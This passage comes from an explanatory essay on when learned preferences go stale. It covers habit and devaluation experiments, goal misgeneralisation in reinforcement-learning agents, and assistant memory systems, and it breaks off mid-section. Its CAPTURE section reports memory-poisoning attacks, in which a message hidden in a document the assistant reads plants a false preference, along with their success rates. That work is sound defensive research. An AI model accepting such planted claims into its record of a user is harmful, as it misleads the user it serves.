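- The action stops producing the outcome. The bus takes a new route that misses the bakery.
- Her needs change. She starts eating breakfast at home and no longer wants bread on the way.
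- A cue separates from the goal. She has learned to get off at a red awning, but the bakery moves and a phone shop keeps the awning.
- She applies the preference in the wrong setting. On holiday in another city, she boards the number 12 there too.

Planning helps if she knows that the bread, the route or her appetite has changed, but it helps less with the awning. If she has learned to treat the awning as a sign of bread, even a good plan will take her to a phone shop. Her preference is still sound when she is on holiday, because it will suit her again when she gets home.

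Needs can change within hours or over decades. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that hunger and arousal alter people's patience and their attitude to risk, and that older people care more about meaningful relationships. People also often value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. A preference can therefore grow stronger even though its outcome has not improved.

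### Rats and unwanted food

Devaluation is a test for habits that makes an action's outcome worthless. Typically, a hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. Researchers then either let it eat its fill of pellets in its home cage, which changes its needs, or make it ill after it eats them, which changes what the pellets are worth to it. Next, they return the rat to the lever, which no longer delivers anything, so the rat can't learn during the test that pressing now brings food it doesn't want. The rat passes if it presses less than it would for food it still wants.

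De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* that rats pass this test after moderate training and fail it after extensive training, the pattern Adams reported in 1982. In later experiments with alcohol as the reward, responding was still sensitive to devaluation after two weeks of training but had become habitual by eight, according to a related study, *Changes in the Influence of Alcohol-Paired Stimuli on Alcohol Seeking*. That study itself found that cues paired with alcohol increased responding more after eight weeks than after two.

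Long training doesn't always have this effect. Rats that can choose between two responses while they learn, as in the experiment with pellets and sugar solution, can stay sensitive to devaluation however long they train. Rats become less sensitive to devaluation when food becomes available after a certain interval than when it depends on the number of presses. Gillan and colleagues add that stress or a weaker link between pressing and food can make habits dominant.

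These experiments show that a preference can persist after its outcome has lost its value, but they can't show how often this happens outside the laboratory. They also measure the preference before the rat has had any chance to correct it, whereas the agent with two levers eventually corrected its own.

### Five failed attempts to train habits in people

In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues reported the same effect of long training in people. Each of their 31 participants learned to press keys for two snacks, then ate one until it was no longer appealing. People who trained for one day pressed less for that snack afterwards, while those who trained for three days kept pressing.

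De Wit and colleagues tried to produce such habits in five experiments between 2011 and 2016. Each compared shorter with longer training and ended with a devaluation test without feedback. If a habit has formed, devaluation should change behaviour less after longer training, and the p-values below are for this effect.

| People | What they worked for | Shorter training | Longer training | Did longer training weaken the effect of devaluation? |
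|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Avoiding a shock | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal | Not detectably (p = .19) |
| 72 | Avoiding a loud noise | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal | Not detectably (p = .062) |
| 43 | Coins in a game | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal | Not detectably (p = .21) |
| 64 | Snacks, in New York | About 1,900 presses | About 8,600 presses | Not detectably |
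| 51 | Snacks, in Amsterdam | About 2,100 presses | About 11,400 presses | Not detectably |

In the first experiment, a signal on the left or right of a screen warned of a shock to the wrist on that side, which participants could prevent by pressing a pedal. The researchers then disconnected the electrode on one wrist and told participants that wrist would receive no more shocks. The share of warnings that people answered by pressing fell by 74 percentage points for the disconnected wrist and by only 2 for the other. Participants could have done this by ignoring one side of the screen, so the second experiment used pictures in the middle of the screen and unpleasant noises in one ear or the other. People with 48 trials of training responded differently from those with 4 (p = .028), but people with 96 trials did not, which is hard to explain if habits grow with practice.

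The third experiment put participants under time pressure. After they had learned which key earned which coin, the researchers announced a stock market crash that had made some of the coins worthless. Participants then had one second to respond to each picture, and pressing for a worthless coin lowered their score. They did about equally well with pictures they had seen 32 times and pictures they had seen 160 times.

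The last two experiments closely followed the original snack study. In both, the results were almost four times as likely if training length did not change the effect of devaluation as if it did. The Amsterdam group also took a faster test in which they had to press only for the snack they preferred. They pressed about 22 times in 27 trials for that snack and about 3 times for the other, with no difference between the one-day and three-day groups. People who had trained for three days were more likely to say they pressed without having to remember to, so the action may have felt more automatic even though they could still stop.

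### Larger replications

De Wit and colleagues suggested that the original study might have succeeded because it took place in a brain scanner, where noise and stress could have weakened deliberate control. Later attempts tested this and other explanations. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that Pool and colleagues ran at several laboratories in 2022. In the analyses they had specified in advance, devaluation reduced pressing by similar amounts after short and long training. Gera and colleagues repeated the task inside a scanner and got almost the same result.

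Both teams then looked at individual participants and found that most people in both training groups did not press less for the snack they had eaten. They concluded that one day of the task might be enough to create habits. If so, three days of training could add little, and the missing effect would suggest strong habits rather than weak ones.

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues argue that many of these people still wanted the snack. Participants knew that nobody would make them eat what they earned during the test, and some might have wanted to save it for later or pressed because they were bored. The researchers therefore ran a similar experiment with money. After one or three days of training, one of the two outcomes began to cost participants money instead of earning it. Most people adjusted their behaviour this time, and longer training again made no detectable difference among the 107 people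 analysed.

The few who kept pressing were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions about the change. The researchers also reanalysed the data from the two earlier studies and found that people seemed more habitual when the snack had lost less of its appeal. They had not planned that reanalysis, and they wrongly predicted that all their own participants would fall into a single group. But their explanation fits the money experiment better than the idea that a single day creates a strong habit, because a strong habit should also have survived the switch to losing money.

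Researchers can also use cues to look for behaviour that ignores an outcome's worth, because cues can prompt people to act without long training. Eder, Mitschke and colleagues (2025), in *Motivational control of habits*, scanned the brains of 41 people who played stockbrokers. Participants learned which shape went with which currency and, separately, which button earned each currency. Seeing a shape then made them press the button for the same currency more, although they had never practised the two together. After the researchers made one currency worthless by setting its exchange rate to zero, its shape no longer had this effect.

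Eder and colleagues had expected more activity in a brain region involved in self-control, which would suggest that people were holding back an urge to press, but they found less. This suggests that the urge depended on what the currency was worth at the time. Participants weren't trained for long, so the experiment can't show what more practice would do. In an earlier study by the same group, a cue for spoiled lemonade lost its effect when people had to drink the lemonade right after the test, but not when they could drink it later. People may act on a change in value only if it affects them immediately.

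### What the human failures show

People may have learned strong habits in these experiments but overridden them. De Wit and colleagues point to an earlier study of the shock task with patients who had obsessive-compulsive disorder. The patients did as well as other people after three trials per signal, but after another 30 they kept pressing more often. Both groups might have formed the same habit and only the patients struggled to suppress it.

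Experiments that leave people little time to think support this explanation. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe studies in which people responded out of habit when they had to answer very quickly, but chose correctly when they had longer to prepare. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports that longer training increased habitual errors in a maze game. The effect remained when the researchers removed the game's early stages and showed only the choice between the arms of the maze (p = .020), although they had expected this change to make habits harder to detect.

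The training may also have been too short or too concentrated. In *Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Relation to History of Early-Life Stress*, five times as much training had no effect on habits, but participants did it all in one session. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* points out that everyday habits form over weeks or months in familiar places, while most laboratory training is brief and takes place somewhere unfamiliar. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which new habits took an average of 66 days to form, ranging from 18 to 254.

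Everyday settings can trigger habits that don't appear in the laboratory. In a field experiment that de Wit and colleagues describe, people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate more of it there than people with weaker habits, even when it was stale. In a meeting room, the strength of the habit made no such difference. Learned preferences may therefore fail more often where a familiar cue prompts the action and people have no reason to stop and think.

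The failed experiments show that healthy adults usually adjust after a few days of practice if they know what has changed and have time to think. They do not show that people lack habits. The results suggest that someone who reads about the new bus route will probably adjust. They are little guide to what someone who never hears of it will do, because the researchers made sure that participants knew about the change.

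### Artificial agents that learned the wrong goal

An artificial agent can fail when its environment changes, even if its task and reward stay the same. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues described agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin always lay at the far right of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agents often ran past it to the far right. They still handled the obstacles well, but they had learned to reach the end of the level instead of the coin. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent stays competent in an unfamiliar situation but pursues a goal its designer did not intend.

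In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied which goal features agents come to prefer. They trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Because the colour and shape always appeared together, following either would have led the agent to its reward. They then trained some of the agents again with a different object. Finally, they tested the agents in new mazes that each contained two objects, using 276 pairs of objects and 100 runs for each pair.

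The agents had fairly consistent preferences about objects they had never had to choose between. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and the scores predicted the more popular object in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour. An agent's preferences also depended on its whole training history, since features of the first goal remained attractive even when they played no part in the second.

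A simple learning rule from psychology shows how this can happen. Each feature of an object has a value, and training raises the values of the features present until they add up to 1:

change in a feature's value = salience × (1 − sum of the values present)

If shape has a salience of 0.7 and colour 0.3, training on a red cross gives the cross shape a value of 0.7 and red a value of 0.3. The second goal is a red ring. Its features start with a total of 0.3 because the agent already values red, so they need to gain only 0.7 more. The ring shape gains 0.49 and red gains 0.21, which brings red to 0.51. The agent now goes reliably to red rings. But between a black cross and a black ring, it prefers the cross, 0.7 to 0.49, although only the ring shape was part of its latest goal.

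Brown and Young found all three effects in their agents. Old values persisted, a feature that appeared in both goals became more attractive, and the new feature gained less value than it would have on its own. Reversing the order of the two goals could change the final preferences considerably. Their model is more complex than this rule and predicted the agents' choices well from the training history alone.

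The researchers chose very simple mazes so that they could vary the training systematically. Still, the results show why good performance is weak evidence that an agent has learned the right preference, because agents that value red, crosses or both behave the same until someone separates the two features.

### Surface features and deeper values

In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on language models that predict what a user wants. In their example, a patient always picks doctors who take time to explain treatments, and those doctors all happen to be family doctors. An assistant might conclude that the patient wants clear explanations or that they want a family doctor.

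In each test, a model read between 5 and 40 examples of a user's choices. Each option paired a moral or social value with a style, and the user always preferred the same pairing. For example, the user might always choose avoiding harm in formal language over pursuing justice in informal language. The model then had to predict whether the user would choose avoiding harm in informal language or pursuing justice in formal language. Across nine models, predictions followed the deeper value (avoiding harm, in this example) over the style only 30% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. More examples made no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Telling the models to go by the deeper value raised the figure to 33%, while having them reason step by step lowered it to 25%.

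The examples fit both explanations equally well, so a model that follows style has not contradicted anything the user did. The researchers call their design a worst case because values and style rarely coincide perfectly in real life. The nine models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, the models tested consistently tended to follow style when the evidence left both possibilities open. A record of the user's wishes based on style will fail as soon as the user's values and usual style favor different choices.

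### Changing users and misapplied memories

Many assistants now keep notes about their users from one conversation to the next. Like the household robot's record of its owner's taste for juice, these notes can go out of date when the user changes. In *VitaBench 2.0*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested language models on this problem with 56 simulated users, who had over 2,000 preferences between them. The models ordered deliveries, arranged visits to shops and restaurants, and booked travel. Between tasks, a user might gain, lose or change a preference. The models had to infer these changes from conversations and from browsing and purchase records, many of which were irrelevant.

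The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed only about 50% of tasks on average, even with the full history in view. Its score fell to 45% when it had to rely on its own notes, and to 43% when a search system retrieved past records for it. Keeping notes also lowered the scores of the other leading models, though it helped some weaker ones. Models generally did worse on later tasks, when more history had accumulated and early mistakes in their notes could carry forward.

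A model can also score poorly because it never inferred a preference, or because it knew the preference and didn't use it. Better notes on the user's preferences would fix only part of the problem. When the researchers gave the models the user's correct preferences, scores improved, but the best family of models still averaged only about 53%.

An assistant can also misapply a preference that the user still has. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who likes to skim novels. When this user asks for a large update to a shop's product catalogue, the assistant might choose a quick check of the data over a thorough one, even though the user's taste in reading has no bearing on the catalogue.

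The researchers wrote 105 such scenarios in fields including health care, finance and law. They ran eight models with no memories of the user, with neutral memories, and with memories of a trait such as impatience or thrift. They measured the share of important settings that changed for the worse compared with having no memories. Depending on the model, this was 5% to 12% with neutral memories and 38% to 83% with memories of the trait.

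Dabas and colleagues refined the scenarios over several rounds to make one of the models, GPT-5.2, fail as badly as possible, so these figures don't estimate how often assistants fail in ordinary use. Shared vocabulary explains part of the effect, since a memory about a "quick" read can suggest a setting called "quick". When the researchers swapped in memories from other scenarios that shared no such words, the effect was 85% as large for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% as large for GPT-5.4.

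Memory software can make the problem worse by dropping the setting in which a preference arose. A remark about novels may become a general note that the user likes things done quickly, with no record that it was about reading. The researchers scanned 6,062 tools in a public registry and flagged 10% as having settings that such notes might influence. They then tried to cause the failure in 50 flagged tools and 50 unflagged ones, and succeeded in 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the unflagged. The scan shows where a misapplied preference could do harm, but measuring how often it does would require observing assistants at work with real users.

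## How to tell whether to trust, override or update a learned preference

An agent usually learns from a surprise that a preference may be out of date. The commuter gets off the number 12 and finds the bakery's bread stale. If the bakery had one bad batch, the stale loaf is noise, and she should trust her preference and come back tomorrow. If it sells old bread on public holidays, the context is different, and she should override the preference on those days but keep it for the rest of the year. If the new owner bakes bad bread, the change is lasting, and she should update the preference. She has to choose where to get off tomorrow before she can be sure which explanation is right.

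### How much of a surprise to believe

Suppose the juice lever usually gives about 10 and one press gives 4. The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity through noisy observations, calculates how far the agent should lower its estimate. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, use these equations:

K = (w + v) / (w + v + s)

new estimate = old estimate + K × (outcome − old estimate)

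Here w is the variance of the agent's estimate, which measures how unsure the agent is of the lever's true value. The variance of any drift in that value since the last press is v, and the variance of the noise in a single outcome is s. K, the Kalman gain, is the fraction of the surprise that the agent should add to its estimate, so it plays the same role as the learning rate in Q-learning.

With w = 1, s = 4 and no drift, K is 1/5 and the estimate falls from 10 to 8.8. If possible drift in the lever's value adds 4 to the variance, K is 5/9 and the estimate falls to about 6.7. The press and the noise are the same in both cases, so the agent revises its estimate more only because the lever's value may have changed.

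Each observation also changes the agent's uncertainty:

new w = (1 − K)(w + v)

Without drift, K falls to 1/6, then 1/7 and so on, which makes the estimate a plain average of everything seen so far. With a drift of 4 before every press, K rises to about 0.62 and stays there. The two-lever agent's learning rate of 0.1 is right in the long run only if the drift's variance is 1/90 of the noise's. The agent took nine presses to give up on spoiled juice because its learning rate suited a lever that hardly ever changes.

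### Telling noise from drift

The formula treats v and s as known, but an agent has to infer both from the outcomes. This is hard because noise and drift both make outcomes vary more, even though noise should slow the agent's learning and drift should speed it up.

The order of the outcomes helps to separate drift from noise. Rewards of 10, 4, 11, 5 and 10 jump about, so a low reward is little help in predicting the next one. Rewards of 10, 11, 5, 4 and 5 vary about as much, but each tends to resemble the one before. Piray and Daw point out that drift strengthens this resemblance between neighbouring outcomes and noise weakens it. Their model uses the pattern to estimate both at once.

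A bad outcome can be due to chance or to a change in circumstances, and a learner that cannot recognise one will blame the other. A learner that cannot recognise chance will therefore abandon good preferences after ordinary bad luck, while one that cannot recognise change will keep preferences that no longer work.

People adjust to change much as they should under the formula. In *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world*, Behrens and colleagues (2007) had participants choose repeatedly between a blue and a green rectangle, one of which was correct each time. Participants tracked how volatile the rewards were and learned faster when conditions were volatile. *Discounting Future Reward in an Uncertain World* reports a similar pattern in 20 people, whose average learning rate was 0.39 with no volatility, 0.55 with low and 0.75 with high.

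People can also set different learning rates for different kinds of outcome. In *Affective bias as a rational response to the statistics of rewards*, participants learned faster from wins than from losses when wins were more volatile, and faster from losses when losses were more volatile. An agent may therefore do better with several learning rates than with one.

Studies that vary only volatility can't show whether people distinguish it from noise. *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology* (Fang and Piray, 2026) describes an online game that varied both, played by 2,532 people. A hidden bird dropped bags of coins, and players moved a bucket to catch them. The bird's movement was real change, or volatility, and the wind that blew the bags about was noise. On average, players learned faster when the bird moved more and slower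 when the wind was stronger.

Individual players differed widely from the average. The researchers identified 349 people who learned faster in strong wind, as though they mistook noise for change, and 315 who learned more slowly when the bird moved more. Another 526 clearly adjusted their learning in the right direction for both, and the rest met the cut-offs for none of these groups. *The relationship between anxious traits and learning about changes in stochasticity* found no general fall in learning rates when noise was high, so people's response to noise may depend on the task.

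### Detecting an abrupt change

A Kalman filter adjusts its estimate by a fraction of each prediction error, and that fraction doesn't depend on the error's size. This suits a value that drifts gradually, but some values change abruptly, such as the quality of a bakery's bread when the bakery gets a new owner. In those cases, a small error is probably noise, while a very large one probably reflects a real change.

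Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, present a method for this case. A run is the stretch of time since the last abrupt change. The agent considers every possible length r for the current run and keeps a probability for each. It also needs a hazard rate, H, which is the chance that a run ends at any given step. After each outcome x, it updates the probabilities as follows:

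P(run continues to length r + 1) ∝ P(r) × P(x | r) × (1 − H)

P(new run begins) ∝ Σ P(r) × P(x | r) × H

P(x | r) is the probability that the agent would have given this outcome using only the last r observations. The symbol ∝ means that the agent divides the results by their total so that they add up to 1. Probability shifts toward the run lengths that predicted the outcome well. To predict the next outcome, the agent averages the predictions from each run length, weighted by these probabilities.

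Suppose the juice lever has long given 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and H is 1/50. The agent is less sure what the lever would give after a change, so it expects the first reward of a new run to be around 5, with a standard deviation of 5. If the next reward is 8, the chance that a new run has begun is 1%. If it is 4, the chance is 42%, because the old run would rarely produce so low a reward. Even after a 4, the agent expects about 7.5 from the next press and still prefers juice to water worth 4.

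If the next press gives 10, the chance that the old run is still going rises to 94%. If it gives 4 again, that chance drops to 2% and the agent expects about 4.2 from then on. An agent with a learning rate of 0.1 would still expect about 8.9 after the same two 4s.

The answer depends on the hazard rate, H. If H were 1/250, the first reward of 4 would give only a 12% chance of a change. Someone has to choose H or the agent has to learn it, and an agent that has experienced only stable surroundings will tend to set it too low.

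Adams and MacKay ran their method on measurements from the drilling of a well, daily returns on the US stock market from 1972 to 1975, and the dates of British coal-mining disasters between 1851 and 1962. In the well data, the estimated run length dropped to zero where the rock changed abruptly. They only demonstrate the method and don't compare its accuracy with that of other methods. The computation at each step grows with the number of observations, but the agent can limit this by discarding very unlikely run lengths.

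Detecting a change in one option doesn't reveal improvements in options the agent has stopped trying. *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) builds the run-length calculation into an agent that chooses among several options. In Thompson sampling, the agent draws one plausible value for each option from its current beliefs and takes the option with the highest draw. The agent therefore occasionally tries options whose value it is unsure of, so it may discover that the water has improved.

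### Repairing stored values without new experience

An agent that has detected a change may still have many cached values that depend on the old conditions. If the juice spoils, the cached values of the lever and the door that leads to it are both wrong. To correct them by experience, the agent has to go through the door and press the lever repeatedly.

Sutton's Dyna, which trains cached values on simulated experience, can avoid this. Once the agent's model includes the spoiled juice, the agent can simulate pressing the lever, get a reward of 0, and lower the cached value without pressing the real lever.

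Imagined experience takes time, so the order matters. Imagining the door before the lever would achieve nothing, because the door's new value would be calculated from the lever's old one. Prioritised sweeping, a method from the early 1990s, starts with the situation whose value would change most, then works backwards through the situations that lead to it, again taking the largest expected changes first.

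But even a large change in a value is worth little if it leaves the agent's choice the same. In 2018, Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw proposed ranking memories for replay by their effect on future reward. *Exploring replay* describes their scheme as a synthesis of Dyna and prioritised sweeping. For each possible update, the agent calculates

priority = gain × need

Gain is the extra reward the agent would get in a situation because the update changed its choice there. Need is how often the agent expects to be in that situation, with later visits counting for less.

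Suppose the agent is standing at the door to the levers, γ is 0.9, and a second door has a cached value of 5. The agent has just tasted spoiled juice from a cup, so juice is now worth 0 in its model. We assume one replay replaces a cached value with the model's value.

| Replay | Change in choice | Gain | Need | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing the juice lever | From juice to water | 3.98 | 0.9 | 3.58 |
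| Pressing the water lever | None | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Opening the first door, before replaying the juice lever | None | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Opening the first door, after replaying the juice lever | To the second door | 1.42 | 1 | 1.42 |

The agent replays the lever, then the door, and walks through the second door without pressing the lever for spoiled juice. But if each replay moved a value only a tenth of the way, one replay of the juice lever would leave its value above that of the water. An agent that always picks the option with the highest value would then calculate a gain of zero and never start replaying. Calculating the gain also requires working out what the update would do, which is most of the computation. The scheme is therefore more useful as a standard for judging replay than as a procedure for carrying it out.

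Human brain activity partly fits this account. Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, found that people replayed possible future paths more strongly before a choice when planning was more useful. After feedback, when no choice was imminent, people replayed paths they had recently visited less often. This later replay seems more likely to protect old memories than to correct the values that matter most for the next decision.

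In *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning*, participants learned where each opening move led, and later learned what the destinations were now worth. They could find the new best opening move only by combining the two memories. The researchers found signs that memories of the opening stage had become active again, but the brain scans they used are too slow to show replay step by step.

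Replay spreads any errors in the agent's model. If the agent hasn't registered that the juice is spoiled, more replay will restore the old value more firmly. In *Curious Meta-Controller*, Hafez, Weber and colleagues (2019) guard against poor models by letting their agent plan only while its model's predictions are improving.

### Preferences tied to a context

Adams and MacKay's method assumes that what happens after a change is unrelated to what came before. An agent using it would treat every public holiday and every return to work as a new situation, and would have to relearn how to handle it each time.

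If contexts recur, the agent can store the context along with the preference. For example, if a commuter stores her preference as "the number 12 on working days in my own city", an unexpected outcome on holiday gives her no reason to revise it.

An agent can also learn how its priorities should depend on its situation. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*, built a simulated explorer with three goals: energy, achievement and safety. They first trained a controller that could act on any weighting of the goals, and then fixed it. Next they trained a separate network to choose the weights from the current state:

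w = e(s)

action = argmax over a of w · Q(s, a, w)

Here s is the explorer's current state, e is the network and w is its list of weights. Q contains a separate value for each goal, so the explorer multiplies these values by the weights, adds them up for each action and takes the action with the highest total. The network's only reward was for the high-level goal, such as surviving for a long time.

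Suppose recharging is worth 8 for energy and 1 for achievement, while exploring is worth 0 and 10. When the battery is low, the network might assign weights of 0.8 to energy and 0.2 to achievement, so recharging scores 6.6 and exploring scores 2. When the battery is full, it might reverse the weights, so recharging scores 2.4 and exploring scores 8. The explorer's preference switches without any change to its stored values.

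This agent did better in tests than agents with fixed weights and agents with hand-written rules. However, the researchers designed the test environments themselves, and the agent can choose only among behaviours its controller has already learned. The researchers use "emotional" to describe how priorities shift with the state, and don't claim that the agent feels anything.

An agent that keeps separate preferences for every weekday, city and mood has little evidence about each, so its estimates are unreliable. It can also explain away any failure by inventing a new context. A context is worth adding if it recurs, if the agent can recognise it before choosing, and if outcomes differ enough between contexts to change the choice.

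### Keeping a record of what someone else wants

An assistant that records a user's preferences faces the same three explanations, but it has only the user's words and behaviour to go on.

Sun, Zhang and Zeng (2025), in *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents*, compare recent behaviour with the long-run trend. Their system scores five features of each exchange, including tone, length and formality. For each feature it keeps a simple average of the last few turns and a slower average that gives old turns gradually less weight. The warning signal is

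change score = |recent average − long-run average| / √(variance of recent average + variance of long-run average)

When the score passes a threshold, the system can rewrite its instructions to the language model.

The researchers illustrate this with a dialogue they wrote, in which a user asks for short jokes and then, at the third turn, for help with a serious task. The length score rises from 0.16 at the second turn to 0.45 at the third and 0.71 at the fourth. Over the same turns, the gap between a recent average of two turns and a slow average, which moves a tenth of the way toward each new score, grows from 0.01 to 0.10 to 0.32. Ten people rated how well the replies fitted the user's wishes, and gave 4.5 out of 5 with the system and 2.2 without it.

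One dialogue is weak evidence. The system also improved the answers of existing memory systems on a larger set of conversations, but the questions in that test measured recall of what was said, not whether the assistant noticed that the user had changed their mind. Two of the five features, length and density of information, come from the assistant's own replies, so an assistant that writes long answers for reasons unrelated to the user's preferences may infer that the user likes them.

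The dialogue also raises a problem with comparing averages. A gap between two averages shows that behaviour has changed, but not whether the change will last. Someone who turns from jokes to a serious task probably still likes jokes. This looks like a change of context, and the right response is to be serious until the task is done.

Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, address this by storing more than the preference. Each record has four parts:

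- the claim, such as "likes spicy food"
- the evidence for it, so that the assistant can give a single purchase less weight than a repeated statement
- the scope, meaning the situations where it applies
- the status, which is active, superseded by a later preference, or retracted

A preference is marked as retracted if the user has asked the assistant to stop using it, though it may still be true. Scope separates one-off instructions from standing preferences. If a user asks for oat milk "for this delivery only", the record keeps the exact quantity for that order, but the request doesn't affect the next one. Old claims stay in the record with a new status, so the assistant can tell a changed preference from one it never knew.

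A language model writes these records from the user's history each time a request arrives, and passes on only those relevant to the request. HabitusMem did better than the other memory systems on two benchmarks. One was VitaBench 2.0, where it also did better than giving the agent the full history. Chen and colleagues had found that keeping notes lowered leading models' scores on that benchmark. But the labels are a language model's judgements, and when the researchers prepared the training examples, they checked the format of the records but not whether their facts were right.

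### When to ask

Someone else can also change a user's record. Suppose an assistant knows that a programmer likes detailed explanations, then reads a message that the user now wants short summaries without code. The programmer may have become a manager, may want brevity only in meetings, or may be joking after a long answer. Or an attacker may have hidden the message in a document the assistant was reading.

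Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, present a system that chooses among six responses to such a claim:

- retain the existing belief
- add a new belief
- narrow the existing belief to a particular setting
- revise the belief
- quarantine the claim, which means storing it where it can't influence replies until other evidence supports it
- ask the user

The system calculates a probability for each response and asks when the probabilities are too evenly spread. The researchers set the threshold so that the system would ask in at most one interaction in twelve.

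The system also distinguishes stable, contextual and temporary beliefs. Before any learned adjustment, confidence halves in about 69 days for stable beliefs, 7 days for contextual ones and 1.4 days for temporary ones. After nine days without contact, confidence in a temporary belief has fallen almost to zero, while confidence in a stable one is still over 90% of its original level. The system replaces a stable belief only after repeated strong evidence.

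Simpler systems often go by how recent a claim is or where it came from. Hossain and colleagues prove a limit on every rule that uses only two facts: how long ago evidence last supported the old belief, and which channel the new claim arrived through. Against the most damaging attacker,

rate of accepting planted claims + rate of rejecting genuine ones ≥ 1 − δ

where δ measures how different planted claims must look from genuine ones on those two facts. It is 0 if an attacker can imitate genuine changes perfectly and 1 if the two never overlap. If δ is 0.3, the error rates add up to at least 0.7, so a rule that rejects only 20% of genuine changes must accept at least 50% of planted ones. Adjusting the rule only exchanges one kind of error for the other.

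More of the user's history can help, because it shows whether the claim fits everything else the user has done. Asking helps in a different way, since it brings in new information. The researchers show that asking is worthwhile if

cost of asking + chance that the answer misleads < chance of error without asking

The system was tested on 480 simulated conversations. In the table, false updates are harmless remarks, such as jokes and typing errors, that the system wrongly stored as preferences.

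| Method | Genuine updates adopted | False updates | Planted claims that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour the most recent statement | 85.7% | 41.2% | 51.6% |
| Accept only what arrives from the user | 74.1% | 19.6% | 20.0% |
| A simpler system with the same training | 82.1% | 12.4% | 15.9% |
| CAPTURE | 83.5% | 8.9% | 11.5% |

CAPTURE misses about 2 percentage points more of the genuine updates than the recency rule does, but it makes nearly four-fifths fewer false ones. That reduction matters because most remarks are not changes of mind. Suppose 10 remarks in 100 signal a real change. At these rates, the recency rule would make about 9 correct updates and 37 false ones, while CAPTURE would make about 8 of each, so half of its updates would still be wrong.

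CAPTURE was also much better at detecting when a user's wishes differed between settings. It narrowed the old belief in 71% of these cases, compared with 4% for a system that simply replaces old claims with new ones.

The main weakness of these results is that language models wrote the test conversations to the researchers' own design, and CAPTURE trained on conversations from the same source. The simpler system with the same training did almost as well, so the labelled examples probably account for much of the benefit. An attacker who adapted to CAPTURE succeeded 24.7% of the time, about as often as against the rule that trusts only the user's channel (22.1%).

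Hossain and colleagues also tested CAPTURE on two datasets they hadn't generated. On an independent set of simulated users with no attackers, the recency rule was slightly better at revising beliefs (0.79 to 0.78), but CAPTURE was better at resolving contradictions (0.72 to 0.58). On the histories of 40 real people, CAPTURE kept most of its lead over the system that replaces old claims. Whenever CAPTURE asked a question in that test, it received the stored correct answer. Asking will probably help less in practice, because users misread questions and tire of them.

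Research on assistants' memory pays more attention to storing information than to deciding when to trust, override or update it. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works and found more on accumulating and retrieving information than on controlling, correcting or giving it up. They warn that a stored preference can silently set the defaults for an action, and that an old summary can override fresh evidence because the assistant retrieves the summary more readily. They propose scoring how a system changes and repairs its records as well as the quality of its answers. A test that checks only whether a reply follows a stored preference gives full marks to an assistant that always follows it, even when it shouldn't. The work by Dabas and colleagues on misapplied memories and CAPTURE's count of false updates are exceptions.

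### One preference, several mornings

The household robot has recorded that its owner likes juice in the morning. Suppose the owner turns juice down on 5% of mornings for no lasting reason while they still like it, and would turn it down on 90% of mornings if they had stopped liking it. The robot initially assigns a 1% chance that the owner has stopped liking juice.

Suppose the owner refuses the juice on an ordinary morning. The chance of a lasting change in preference rises from 1% to 0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05), or about 15%. The robot should take the glass away, trust its record and bring juice again tomorrow. If the owner drinks it then, the chance falls to about 2%.

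Suppose the owner has a cold on the morning of the refusal, and the robot had estimated a 30% chance that a cold would put the owner off juice. After the refusal, there is an 86% chance that the cold is the reason, an 11% chance that the refusal means nothing and a 3% chance of a lasting change. The robot should override the preference and bring tea until the cold is over, but leave its record of the preference unchanged.

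High stakes can justify an override even when the preference almost certainly hasn't changed. If the owner starts a medicine that has a 3% chance of reacting badly with juice, and the reaction would be 100 times as bad as missing a glass, the robot should hold back the juice until it has checked. It doesn't need to update the learned preference, because the owner still likes juice.

When the cold is over, the robot offers juice again. If the owner drinks it, the chance of a lasting change drops to 0.3%, and the robot can go back to trusting its record, perhaps with a note about colds. If the owner refuses, the chance rises to 35%, which makes this a good time to ask. If the answer would mislead the robot 5% of the time, and the interruption is as bad as another 5% chance of error, then asking is as bad as a 10% chance of error, well below the 35% chance that keeping the record would be a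 mistake.

If the robot can't reach the owner, it can wait a day. If the owner refuses again while healthy, the chance that the change is lasting would rise to about 91%, and the robot should then update its record. It should keep the old preference, marked as superseded, in case the owner asks for juice again in the summer.

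## How to weigh reward now against outcomes later

An agent can know exactly what acting on a learned preference will bring and still not know how much weight to give that preference. The household robot may be certain that its owner wants juice this morning, but it also has to consider the owner's teeth in ten years. The discount factor, γ, lets the robot compare the two by setting how much a later reward counts relative to an immediate one.

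Suppose an agent can have a reward of 3 now or 10 in ten steps. Waiting is better if

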